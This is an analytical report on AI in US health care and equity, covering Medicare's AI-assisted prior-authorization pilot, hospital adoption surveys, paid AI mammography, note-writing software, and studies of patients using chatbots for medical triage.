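Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has seldom required doctors to get approval before treating a patient. In January 2026, a six-year pilot called WISeR introduced advance approval for more than a dozen procedures in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private companies review the requests with the help of AI. If a doctor doesn't submit a request, the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays it.

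CMS justifies the pilot as a way to reduce waste. In its *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025), it estimates that a quarter of US health spending does not improve anyone's health. The pilot covers treatments that CMS considers vulnerable to fraud or overuse, such as skin substitutes for chronic wounds and knee arthroscopy for arthritis. It excludes emergency care and services whose delay would put patients at substantial risk, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CMMI Model to Test Prior Authorization in Traditional Medicare* (2025). CMS also cites an earlier programme that required advance approval for repeated ambulance trips. An evaluation of that programme found no increase in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths, even though Medicare refused some patients the rides.

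Refusing a useless treatment spares the patient an operation and does them no harm. But the companies earn a share of the money Medicare saves, which gives them a reason to refuse useful treatment too. As safeguards, CMS requires a licensed clinician to review every refusal, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. Doctors can also resubmit a refused request as often as they like, at the company's expense, according to a CMS Q&A posted by Warren County, New Jersey.

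The appeal penalty works only if people appeal. KFF found that patients and doctors in Medicare Advantage appealed about 12 percent of refused requests in 2023, and more than 80 percent of those appeals succeeded. If people appeal as rarely under WISeR, a company would lose its fee for only about one wrongful refusal in eight. Resubmission should reverse some of the other wrongful refusals, but it takes staff time that a small clinic may not have.

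Decisions were often late at the start. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. New Jersey's contractor had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, although it was supposed to decide within three. Arizona's had sent no decision letters. CMS questioned "denial patterns" at the company in Washington State, where 16 hospitals reported in April that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks. Patients there used to have the whole procedure within about two weeks.

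The letters became public because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for them. According to the group's *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026), its records include reports of patient harm. In *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026), doctors and patients call the trial "horrendous". The foundation opposes the programme, and complaints do not show how often refusals were wrong. Hanson notes that CMS's letters do not establish whether anyone lost necessary care. The companies mostly blamed a rushed start, and CMS postponed two of the procedures in April, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*.

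GAO, Congress's audit office, found in May 2026 that CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress before starting it. A Senate attempt to repeal the pilot failed 46 to 50 in July, and a House committee's ban on funding it has stalled. The current spending law, which left the pilot running, expires on 11 December 2026.

WISeR applies to rich and poor patients alike, but a patient with money can pay for a refused injection or travel to a state outside the pilot, and a large hospital can hire people to handle the paperwork, as some in Washington have done. CMS requires the companies to report how many requests they approve, refuse and later reverse. CMS also has records of which Medicare patients have Medicaid, so it could publish those figures separately for the poorest patients.

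## Surveys and claims data on who gets the tools

Even an accurate and unbiased tool doesn't help a patient whose hospital doesn't have it. In the earlier worked example, a tool widened the gap between affluent and poor patients if its reach among the poor was less than half its reach among the affluent. Researchers can rarely measure reach by patients' income, so they rely on hospital surveys, insurance claims and what patients choose when they have to pay.

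### What US hospitals have installed

The American Hospital Association surveys US hospitals every year about their computer systems. In *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) analysed 2,174 hospitals' answers from 2024. Of these hospitals, 31.5 percent used generative AI (AI that produces new text or images, such as an LLM) inside their electronic record system, and another 24.7 percent planned to within a year.

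| Type of hospital | Using generative AI in 2024 | Planning to within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 38.5% | 29.2% |
| Independent | 16.3% | 15.0% |
| Urban | 35.5% | 28.9% |
| Rural | 25.4% | 18.2% |
| Fifth with the largest share of Medicaid patients | 24.4% | 27.1% |
| All other hospitals by Medicaid share | 33.3% | 24.1% |
| Record system from Epic | 48.8% | 27.1% |
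| Record system from Oracle | 15.6% | 22.8% |
| Record system from CPSI/Evident | 3.0% | 5.0% |

Independent hospitals used generative AI at 42 percent of the rate of hospitals in larger systems, below the break-even point of 50 percent. But many independent hospitals serve well-off towns, so hospitals with the most Medicaid patients are a better proxy for poorer patients' access. Those hospitals used generative AI at 73 percent of the rate of other hospitals.

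The largest differences were between hospitals with different record-system vendors. Epic, the market leader, can add an LLM to screens that clinicians already use, so the hospital needs few engineers of its own. A hospital whose vendor offers nothing similar has to buy a tool elsewhere and connect it to its records. After adjusting for vendor, experience with older kinds of AI and other characteristics, Everson and colleagues found no significant lag among rural or independent hospitals. Epic hospitals were still 22 percentage points more likely than Oracle hospitals to be using generative AI or planning to.

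Epic's system is expensive, and a small hospital that can't afford it also doesn't get the AI that comes with it. Adjusting for the vendor removes this part of the effect of being poor, so the adjustment doesn't show that money is unimportant.

*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 61 percent of 2,203 hospitals used generative AI inside the record system in 2025, nearly double the share a year earlier and more than had planned to. The paper's headline figure of 77 percent also counts tools outside the record system, which the 2024 figure left out. After adjustment, hospitals in the most deprived fifth of areas were 5.5 percentage points less likely than others to have generative AI, and the most profitable fifth of hospitals were 10.6 points more likely. Hospitals with many Medicaid patients no longer lagged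 in adoption.

Older predictive tools, which score patients for risks such as readmission, have spread less evenly. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that use rose from 31 to 37 percent at independent hospitals and from 81 to 86 percent at hospitals in larger systems, which left the gap at about 50 points. The gap for generative AI in 2024 was only 22 points, mostly because few hospitals of any kind had it yet. That year, hospitals in larger systems were about 2.3 times as likely as independent hospitals to use predictive AI and about 2.4 times as likely to use generative AI.

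These surveys count a hospital as a user even if only one department has the tool, and they can't show which patients benefit. Only about half of the hospitals reply. Weighting adjusts for characteristics such as size and region, but hospitals with better computer systems may still be overrepresented because they are more willing to answer. In 2025, 73 percent of hospitals used AI to write notes, 54 percent used it for clinical decision support and 41 percent used it to recommend treatments, so many had generative AI but no tool that offered anything like a second opinion.

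### Telehealth and rural hospitals

Liu (2026), in *Telehealth Scale and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Tiers Across Clinical and Operational Domains*, found that the number of video visits was the strongest predictor of which of 6,173 US hospitals use AI most, ahead of spending per bed and total patient visits. Among hospitals that reported a number, the median was 2,400 video visits a year for the heaviest users of clinical AI and 90 for lighter users. This makes sense because hospitals that run video visits already have the connections, data and trained staff that AI needs.

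The method probably exaggerates the link between telehealth and AI. More than half of the hospitals gave no figure for video visits, and Liu treated hospitals that skipped the AI questions as having no AI. The group with no reported clinical AI included 89 percent of the hospitals that gave no figure for video visits and 11 percent of those that gave one. The link may therefore partly reflect which hospitals completed the survey. Liu also notes that data from a single point in time can't show whether telehealth leads to AI.

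Rural hospitals were less likely to be heavy users of AI than city hospitals with the same number of video visits. There is also little research on what works for them. In *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States*, Brown and Davis (2025) found only 26 studies published from 2010 to April 2025, although about 56 million Americans live in rural or borderline rural areas. Twelve were about data or research infrastructure, 14 were about predictive models, and none tested generative AI. Few went beyond designing a model to using it in care.

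*Patients Wary of Governments, Companies Pushing AI as a Rural Healthcare Solution* (Zionts and Tahir, 2026) reports that the federal $50 billion Rural Health Transformation Program will bring many new AI tools to rural areas, with little evidence that they improve access or health there. The programme also pays for much besides AI. Brown and Davis warn that planned cuts to Medicaid payments could close more rural hospitals, which would then be unable to use subsidised tools. An Oklahoma researcher interviewed by Taylor (2026), in *AI use is growing in healthcare*, argues for investment in hospitals that can't afford to evaluate AI and introduce it safely.

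### Insurance claims

Claims show what clinicians did and billed for, which surveys do not. In a 2023 study in *NEJM AI*, Kevin Wu, James Zou and colleagues searched 11 billion US claims from January 2018 to June 2023 for AI-specific billing codes. Only two uses, assessing coronary artery disease and detecting diabetic eye disease, had more than 10,000 claims each. AI use was more common in higher-income, metropolitan postal areas with academic medical centres.

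That pattern fits the early phase of the inverse equity hypothesis, in which better-off people benefit first. But the study covers a period when hardly anyone used these devices, before LLMs reached many hospitals. Claims data also miss any AI that has no billing code, including note-taking software, most risk scores and AI readings of screening mammograms. As more AI comes bundled with the record system, claims will capture a smaller share of it.

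### Checking that a tool works locally

Hospitals may benefit differently from the same tool because their patients and record-keeping differ. A hospital can find out how well a tool works by comparing the tool's past predictions with what happened to the hospital's own patients, but this takes analysts, clean data and time.

Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota School of Public Health and colleagues analysed answers from 2,425 hospitals to the 2023 survey. About 65 percent used predictive models. Of those, 61 percent had tested the models' accuracy on their own patients and 44 percent had tested them for bias, according to Healthcare Dive. Testing was more common at hospitals that had high profit margins, belonged to larger systems or built their own models.

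Both figures count only hospitals that had tested most or all of their models, and many of the others had tested a few. Chang and colleagues found that these shares had risen by 2024 to 71 percent for accuracy and 57 percent for bias. Another 21 percent of hospitals didn't know whether anyone had tested for bias.

Everson and colleagues compared hospitals that already had generative AI with those planning to add it within a year. Hospitals that had checked their older models for accuracy and bias and monitored them after launch were 12 percentage points less likely to be in the first group than hospitals that had done only one of these checks. Some early adopters seem to have relied on the vendor's assurances.

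Vendors' figures can be too optimistic. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled 22 studies that tested Epic's prediction tools on outside patients. It measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a patient who develops the condition than to one who doesn't. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

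| Epic tool | AUROC reported by Epic | Pooled AUROC in outside studies |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The performance of the sepsis tool, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, also varied greatly between hospitals. In one study of nine hospitals, its AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. It was lowest, at 0.54 and 0.56, in the two hospitals where sepsis was most common, affecting about 12 percent of patients compared with 4 to 8 percent in the other seven.

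At the University of Michigan, the tool caught only a third of sepsis cases at the alert level the hospital used, and 12 percent of its alerts were correct. If nobody checks the tool's accuracy, nurses may learn to ignore the alerts while managers still believe the hospital has effective sepsis screening.

The tool that predicts missed appointments could waste expert attention in another way. At JPS Health Network, the public health system in Fort Worth, Texas, its AUROC was 0.58. A clinic that uses such a tool to decide which patients to double-book will often be wrong, and when both patients turn up, they have to share one slot.

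Epic lets hospitals adjust its models to their own data, but that requires the same scarce analysts. Gulamali, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue in *Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity* that a law requiring every hospital to test its tools could therefore widen the gap, because poorer hospitals would have to give the tools up. They want public money for regional centres that would help small hospitals choose, test and monitor AI, as federal centres did for electronic records. By 2014, 89 percent of the practices that had joined one of those centres had adopted electronic records, compared with 58 percent of the rest. Practices that joined were probably more interested in electronic records to begin with, so the centres may explain only part of the difference.

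### Paying extra for an AI mammogram

Access to AI mammography can depend on whether the patient pays, because US insurers don't pay separately for AI to read a screening mammogram and some practices charge patients for it. Applied Radiology's *Women Will Pay for AI-Enhanced Breast Cancer Screening* (2024) describes a study of ten practices that screened 747,604 women in a year and offered them an AI programme for a fee. More than a third of the women signed up.

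The fee also bought access to extra expert attention that women who didn't pay did not have. The software read each enrolled woman's mammogram, and if its result differed from the first radiologist's, a breast specialist looked at the images too.

Radiologists found cancer 43 percent more often among the women who paid to join the programme than among those who didn't. Part of that difference would have appeared even if the software had done nothing, because the women chose whether to join. A woman whose mother had breast cancer, for example, has more reason to pay and is also more likely to have cancer.

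The researchers attribute 21 points of the 43 to the programme and 22 to the higher risk of the women who enrolled. Suppose radiologists find 5 cancers per 1,000 women who don't pay and 7.15 per 1,000 women who do. If higher risk alone accounts for 22 points, they would have found 6.1 per 1,000 among the paying women without the programme. The programme would then have added about 1 cancer per 1,000, an increase of 17 percent.

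The estimate depends on how well the researchers accounted for risk. Both people quoted work for DeepHealth, the company that makes the software, and they say randomized trials are needed to remove the effect of self-selection. MASAI, a Swedish randomized trial, also found more cancers with AI, though it used different software and a different way of reading images.

The practices also called back 21 percent more of the paying women for further images, and a recall was 15 percent more likely to reveal cancer. Multiplying the two increases gives a detection rate about 39 percent higher, close to the reported 43 percent. About half of the extra detection therefore came with extra recalls. A recall may mean another bill and another day off work, which are harder for a poorer woman to manage even if she can afford the original fee.

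The study gives no breakdown by income, but experiments show that price affects demand. Grayson Baird of Brown University and colleagues asked 2,534 women over 40 whether they would pay a randomly chosen price for AI to read their mammogram. At $50, 24.4 percent said yes, compared with 17.1 percent at $200 and 13.4 percent at $500, according to AuntMinnie's *Accuracy, ads influence women's willingness to pay for AI mammography*. A tenfold increase in price cut the share who said yes by less than half, so a practice could earn far more by charging a high fee to a small group of patients than a low fee to a larger one.

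The wording of the offer affected willingness to pay as much as the difference between a $50 and a $500 price. About 25 percent would pay after seeing good accuracy rates, but only 14 percent after seeing good error rates. These were hypothetical choices, and more women enrolled at the ten practices than said they would pay $50 in the experiment.

### What happened when a $45 fee ended

An older technology gives some idea of what would happen if practices stopped charging. 3D mammography, which images the breast from several angles, reached US clinics in 2011, but many insurers were slow to cover it. One academic centre charged women $45 and refunded it if their insurer paid. It dropped the fee in January 2021, by which time most insurers covered the scan.

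*Effect of Fee Removal on the Use of Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (2025) followed 13,284 women who had screening both before and after the fee was removed. Use of 3D mammography rose from 83.7 to 91.5 percent. The increase was 6.2 points larger among Black and Hispanic women than among white women, and 5.0 points larger among Asian women. It was 7.1 points larger among women who didn't speak English than among those who did, and 5.2 points larger among women from more deprived areas than among those from less deprived areas. It was also 6.7 points larger among women on Medicaid than among those on Medicare, and 5.1 points larger among women with commercial insurance than among those on Medicare.

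A modest and often refundable charge had evidently deterred some women, and disadvantaged women more often. But the fee probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because 3D mammography was becoming standard everywhere and groups that already used it almost universally had little room to increase. The researchers also followed only women who came both before and after the change, so the figures leave out anyone who stopped attending. They report that some inequality remained after the fee ended.

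The AI fee may exclude more people than the fee for 3D mammography did. Women usually get no reimbursement for it, and nearly two-thirds of those in the ten practices did not enrol. At the academic centre, about a sixth of women went without 3D mammography when it cost $45.

### Software that writes the notes

The most widely used generative AI in US hospitals records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the clinical note. Doctors spend a great deal of time on notes, so this software could free some of that time for patients.

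Yang and Graetz (2026), in *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors*, found that 62.6 percent of 2,784 US hospitals using Epic's record system had ambient AI tools in June 2025. The adjusted rate was 70 percent at nonprofit hospitals, 45 percent at government hospitals and 29 percent at for-profit ones. It was 68 percent in the most profitable quarter of hospitals and 58 percent in the least profitable, and 65 percent in metropolitan areas and 54 percent elsewhere.

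Contrary to that pattern, hospitals that receive extra Medicare payments for treating many low-income patients had slightly higher adoption than the rest, at 64 versus 58 percent. But the study covers only hospitals that could already afford Epic. Yang and Graetz also counted every hospital in a health system as an adopter if the system had the software, so a small rural branch may be counted without having it.

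AI scribes save clinicians a modest amount of time. *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* compared clinicians with and without the software. Median time in the record system fell by 2.0 minutes per appointment for users and by 0.4 minutes for the others. The time users spent on notes after hours did not change. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation*, a review, cites a multisite study in which clinicians spent 13.4 fewer minutes in the record system for every eight hours of scheduled appointments and saw 0.49 more patients a week.

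For a clinician with 40 hours of appointments a week, those figures mean about 67 minutes saved. Half an extra visit takes perhaps 12 minutes, which leaves 55 minutes unexplained. The clinician may have gone home earlier, answered messages or looked at patients instead of the screen. Data on time spent in the record system can't show how the clinician used that time.

Hospitals have a financial reason to prefer more visits. *Large Language Models in Surgery* describes a study in which AI combined with human note-takers cut clinicians' work outside hours by 41.7 percent and raised their financial productivity by 12.1 percent within 50 days. At a conference in November 2026, doctors disagreed about where the time saved by AI would go (*Doctors disagree on whether AI's time savings will reach patients*, Health Data Management, 2026). Haider Warraich, a cardiologist who manages research for the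 US government, asked what incentive a health system has to give patients longer visits. Carolyn Jasik of the health company Verily thought AI would bring doctors closer to patients but agreed that the payment system is an obstacle. She expects two tiers of care, with some patients buying extra time.

More visits aren't necessarily worse for poorer patients. Half an extra visit a week is roughly 23 a year for each clinician. At a clinic with a two-month waiting list, using those visits to see people who are waiting may do more good than giving current patients another minute. Longer visits may be a better use of the time at a practice whose patients already get prompt appointments.

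### Poorer countries

Differences between countries are much larger than those between US hospitals. According to a review in *Nature Health*, well over half a billion people live in low-income countries, but these countries account for less than 1 percent of the world's use of generative AI for any purpose, not only medicine. Poor connectivity, little local data and weak support for local languages limit the use of generative AI in health care there.

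Many of the best-known successes come from countries that are not among the poorest. South Africa's MomConnect, which has reached more than 5 million pregnant women since 2014, now uses LLMs to help sort their questions by urgency. In China, more than 300 hospitals have installed DeepSeek, a Chinese LLM that hospitals can run on their own computers. The reviewers caution that few trials have measured how such systems affect patients.

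Small amounts of funding are beginning to reach Africa. In January 2026, the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced Horizon1000, a $50 million project to bring AI to 1,000 African primary care clinics by 2028, starting in Rwanda. The LLM cost very little to run in the Kenyan trial, so most of each clinic's share, about $50,000, could pay for devices, connections and training.

### A safety-net hospital's warning

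Sam Amirfar, an administrator at an independent safety-net hospital in Brooklyn, expects AI to follow the pattern of earlier health technology, in which patients at such hospitals "are often the last to benefit". In Amirfar (2026), *I Hope You Are Doing Well*, he notes that when electronic records became standard, small hospitals lagged large ones by more than 34 points in adopting comprehensive systems. During the pandemic, patients who were Black, spoke no English or lived in low-income areas were less likely to complete video visits. He suggests that we may soon measure disparity by which version of an AI model a hospital can afford.

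Predictive AI has followed this pattern. In 2024, 96 percent of large hospitals and 59 percent of small ones used it, a gap of 37 points. Richwine and colleagues note that hospitals have adopted generative AI faster than they adopted electronic records between 2011 and 2014, when the government was paying them to. Generative AI also seems to be spreading more evenly. After adjustment, large hospitals were only about 9 points more likely than small ones to have it in 2025. Critical access hospitals, which are small and remote, were significantly behind in predictive AI but not in generative AI. One likely reason is that a note-writing tool depends less on well-organised patient data than a risk score does.

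Amirfar would require any AI diagnostic tool that insurers approve for commercially insured patients to be available to Medicaid patients too. He also proposes lower prices for hospitals with many Medicaid patients, and federal funding for 90 percent of the cost of introducing AI at critical access hospitals. The Medicaid requirement would not help with AI mammography, because patients pay for it themselves and no insurer has to approve it. They would stop paying only if insurers, including Medicaid, covered the AI reading.

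Individual doctors can also get AI without waiting for their hospital. *Workplace Policy Awareness, Training, and Supervisory Support*, a study of nurses, notes that clinicians can use general chatbots such as ChatGPT for free. Garewal (2026) reports in *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold* that 81 percent of doctors in an American Medical Association survey of 1,692 in early 2026 used AI at work, up from 38 percent in 2023. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* that many doctors use it for clinical decisions despite worries about its accuracy.

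A doctor at a poor clinic can therefore consult much the same model as one at a famous hospital. But the chatbot doesn't open the patient's record by itself, and typing in the relevant history takes time that a doctor with ten-minute visits doesn't have. And no one at the clinic has tested the chatbot's advice on the patients there.

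## Patients who ask AI for medical advice on their own

Patients can consult the same chatbots as their doctors without a clinic having to buy anything. No clinician sees the answer first, so this is unsupervised AI. Researchers can measure how widely it reaches rich and poor people more easily than they can for hospital software, because they can ask people whether they use it.

### Who asks

KFF (2026) polled 1,343 American adults in February and March 2026. Of these, 32 percent had asked AI about their physical or mental health in the past year, while 80 percent had asked a health professional. When KFF (2026) polled another 2,480 adults in May, 29 percent used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17 percent in June 2024.

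Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, in which 34 percent used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons, such as working out the cause of a symptom.

| Group | Use chatbots for health |
|---|---|
| Upper income | 48% |
| Middle income | 33% |
| Lower income | 28% |
| Four-year college degree | 44% |
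| Some college | 34% |
| High school or less | 23% |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 44% |
| Aged 30 to 49 | 40% |
| Aged 50 to 64 | 32% |
| Aged 65 and over | 17% |

KFF's May poll found less variation than Pew did, with about three in ten adults using AI for health each month across income and education groups, although KFF also says users tend to have higher incomes. Pew counted anyone who ever uses a chatbot for health, so richer people may be more likely to have tried one but not much more likely to use one regularly.

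By Pew's figures, lower-income adults use chatbots for health at 58 percent of the upper-income rate, just above the 50 percent break-even point in the earlier worked example. But that example assumed the tool works equally well for both groups, which is doubtful for a chatbot whose answers depend on the user's questions.

The mismatch between chatbot use and medical need is clearer for age. People over 65 have the most illness and use chatbots least. Some of them benefit when a son or daughter asks on their behalf. This is common enough that Microsoft's *Health Check*, an analysis of how people use its Copilot chatbot, discusses it separately.

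Insured and uninsured adults differ in their use of AI mainly for mental health. A KFF poll found that 30 percent of uninsured adults had asked AI for mental health advice, compared with 14 percent of insured adults, while use for physical health did not differ by insurance. Texas 2036's *AI is reshaping how some Americans get health information*, which draws on the same poll, reports that 40 percent of uninsured adults and 31 percent of insured adults had asked AI about physical or mental health.

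### In addition to a doctor or instead of one

Most people who ask AI about their health want a quick answer. In KFF's first poll, 65 percent of users called this a major reason, and 41 percent wanted to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. Only 19 percent gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, and 18 percent said they lacked a regular provider or an appointment. But among users with household incomes under $40,000, 32 percent named cost.

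Raynes and Maese, in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, report an even larger difference by income in a Gallup survey of more than 5,500 adults in late 2025. Among people who had recently used AI for health advice, 32 percent of those in households earning less than $24,000 had turned to it because they couldn't pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2 percent of those in households earning $180,000 or more.

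The surveys define income and use differently, so combining them gives only rough figures. If 28 percent of lower-income adults use chatbots for health, and a third of those do so because they can't afford a doctor, that is about 9 in every 100 lower-income adults. In the richest group, 48 percent use chatbots for health and 2 percent of those do so for that reason, or about 1 in 100. Richer people seem to use chatbots more overall, but poorer people are far more likely to use them because of cost.

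Most users use AI alongside ordinary care. In the Gallup survey, 59 percent of recent users did their own research with AI before seeing a doctor, and 56 percent did so afterwards. But 14 percent said that AI's advice had led them to skip a visit in the past 30 days. Raynes and Maese estimate that this represents about 14 million adults, which looks too high. West Health (2026), Gallup's partner in the survey, estimates that about 66 million people have used AI for health information, and 14 percent of that is about 9 million.

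KFF, which asked about this differently, found that 58 percent of people who had used AI for physical health later saw a doctor or other provider, and 42 percent of those who had used it for mental health saw a professional. Young adults followed up least. About 36 percent of people under 30 had asked AI about physical health and 21 percent had asked and not followed up, so more than half of the young users never took the question to a clinician. Many of them probably had no need to, since people also ask chatbots about diet and exercise. The surveys don't show how many made a sensible decision to stay at home and how many missed an illness.

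The companies' own data are weaker evidence of need than they seem. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health, and that seven in ten US health conversations take place outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8am to 5pm. If that means weekdays only, clinic hours make up 27 percent of the week, so 73 percent of conversations would fall outside them if use were spread evenly around the clock. People sleep for part of that time, so they probably use it somewhat more in the evening, but not a great deal more.

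OpenAI also counts more than 580,000 health messages a week from places more than a 30-minute drive from a general hospital. But the state totals in its table for a sample month add up to about 555,000 for the whole month, so OpenAI may have given the wrong period for one of the figures. The counts also don't show how many people sent the messages or whether those people also had a doctor.

Microsoft (2026) analysed more than 500,000 health conversations that people had with Copilot in January. Nearly one in five were about the symptoms or condition of the user or someone they were asking for. The largest category, at 40 percent, was general health information.

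### Where the conversation breaks down

Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether access to an LLM helps ordinary people make medical decisions. They recruited 1,298 UK adults and gave each one or two written scenarios to act out, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to name the conditions they thought relevant and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly web search or their own knowledge.

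When the researchers gave the LLMs the full scenario directly, the LLMs named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 percent. People using the same LLMs named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2 percent.

The control group chose the right action about as often as the LLM users, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the LLM users (95 percent confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). If a third of the LLM users named one, about 47 percent of the control group did.

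| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM alone, given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| LLM mentioned one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant gave one as the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Some of the loss happened because participants left out necessary information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues examined, the first message gave only part of what was needed, though in 7 of those 16 the participant supplied more later. The LLMs also made mistakes. Two participants described symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

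An even larger share was lost after the LLM had mentioned the right condition. The LLMs suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 percent were correct. Participants' final lists were correct 38.7 percent of the time, so participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions. Here the judgement burden falls on people with no medical training.

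A more capable model could reduce the first loss by asking better questions, as a doctor does. More medical knowledge would do little to reduce the second, since the model had already shown the right answer, but a model that committed more clearly to that answer might help.

The experiment has weaknesses. Its LLMs date from 2024, and the participants were paid £2.25 to imagine an illness. A person in real pain might try harder, or might panic. Real patients also have to notice which symptoms matter, whereas participants were given them in writing. The control group's advantage may not last, because search engines now often show an AI-written summary above the results.

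Companies can't easily find these failures without human testers. When Bean and colleagues had an LLM play the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, and its scores on individual scenarios were unrelated to real people's scores.

### Missed emergencies

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. Within weeks, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues had tested it on 60 written cases (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They ran each case in 16 versions that varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced a barrier to care such as having no insurance, and whether a friend or relative played the symptoms down. The chatbot had to choose one of four lettered recommendations, ranging from "monitor at home" to "go to the emergency department".

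ChatGPT Health sent patients to the emergency department too late in 33 of 64 answers about clear emergencies (52 percent). Those answers covered only two illnesses. In 28 of 32 answers, it underrated an asthma attack that an inhaler had failed to relieve. In 5 of 32, it underrated diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. It missed none of the emergencies in a further 128 answers about textbook cases such as stroke and meningitis. Two illnesses can't give a reliable rate for emergencies in general, but they show a kind of case that the tool handled badly, in which the danger is that the illness will get worse.

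When patients could safely have stayed at home, ChatGPT Health told 65 percent of them to see a doctor. In borderline cases, its advice was more likely to change if a friend had reassured the patient, and the changes were slightly more often towards less urgent care. One case described a man who had thought about taking pills. A banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 answers when the case gave only his symptoms, but in none when it also included normal blood test results. Race, sex and barriers to care made no significant difference, though the test was too small to rule out a meaningful one.

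OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the test was "a misleading reflection" of the chatbot's "performance in real-world scenarios". In Medical Economics, the company said that the chatbot is meant for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of people had access to it.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested part of this objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. ChatGPT Health was unavailable in Australia, so they gave the original 60 cases to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, varying the wording of the question and the form of the answer.

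| Format, on the same four emergency cases | Emergencies underrated |
|---|---|
| Original wording, answer as a letter | 17% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it, answer as a letter | 21% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it, answer in free text | 50% |

In every free-text answer counted as a miss, the model recommended same-day care, which the scale ranks below "emergency department now". About 60 percent of free-text answers also told patients to seek more urgent care if something they checked or reported turned out badly, but a single-message test can't include that follow-up.

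The answer format evidently matters a great deal, but its effect is inconsistent. In an asthma case that Fraile Navarro and colleagues wrote themselves, three models recommended emergency care in no more than 24 percent of answers when they had to pick a lettered option, and in 25 out of 25 when they wrote freely. On the original cases, writing freely made the results worse. Their reply is good evidence against treating 52 percent as a fixed property of chatbots, but it doesn't show that chatbots are safe. "See a doctor today" may be adequate advice for someone whose doctor will see them within the hour, but an uninsured person with no doctor may respond to it by waiting overnight.

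Newer models still miss some serious cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three chatbots on questions about breathing problems. On high-risk questions, ChatGPT-5.5 underrated the urgency in 4 of 50 answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, ChatGPT underrated 10 percent of cases, Gemini 16 percent and the Chinese chatbot Doubao 22 percent. Companies have since replaced these models too. Both comparisons also used prepared questions, so they measure only how chatbots perform without patients, which was already good in Bean's experiment.

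Studies of purpose-built triage tools give some idea of what real users do. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found that the tools underrated the urgency of between 2 and 17 percent of cases, and that no study reported a serious adverse event caused by the tool. In one of the studies, however, 53 percent of people whom the tool classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. Patients evidently don't always act on correct advice, and the cost of an emergency visit gives poor Americans a good reason not to.

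### What a good answer depends on

How much a chatbot helps depends on how well the user can describe the problem. Everyday language does little harm if the facts are all there. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues rewrote cases in a patient's voice but kept every fact, the models did slightly better with letter answers (84 percent against 82) and slightly worse with free-text ones (79 percent). Bean's participants did badly because facts were missing. Short training may help, as the Chinese videos on how to talk to a chatbot did, although rural users gained less than urban ones.

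Bean's participants may not have been typical of people with poor literacy. They were matched to the UK population on demographics, but they all had to speak English and had signed up to a website that pays people to take part in studies. People who struggle to read or type would probably have done worse.

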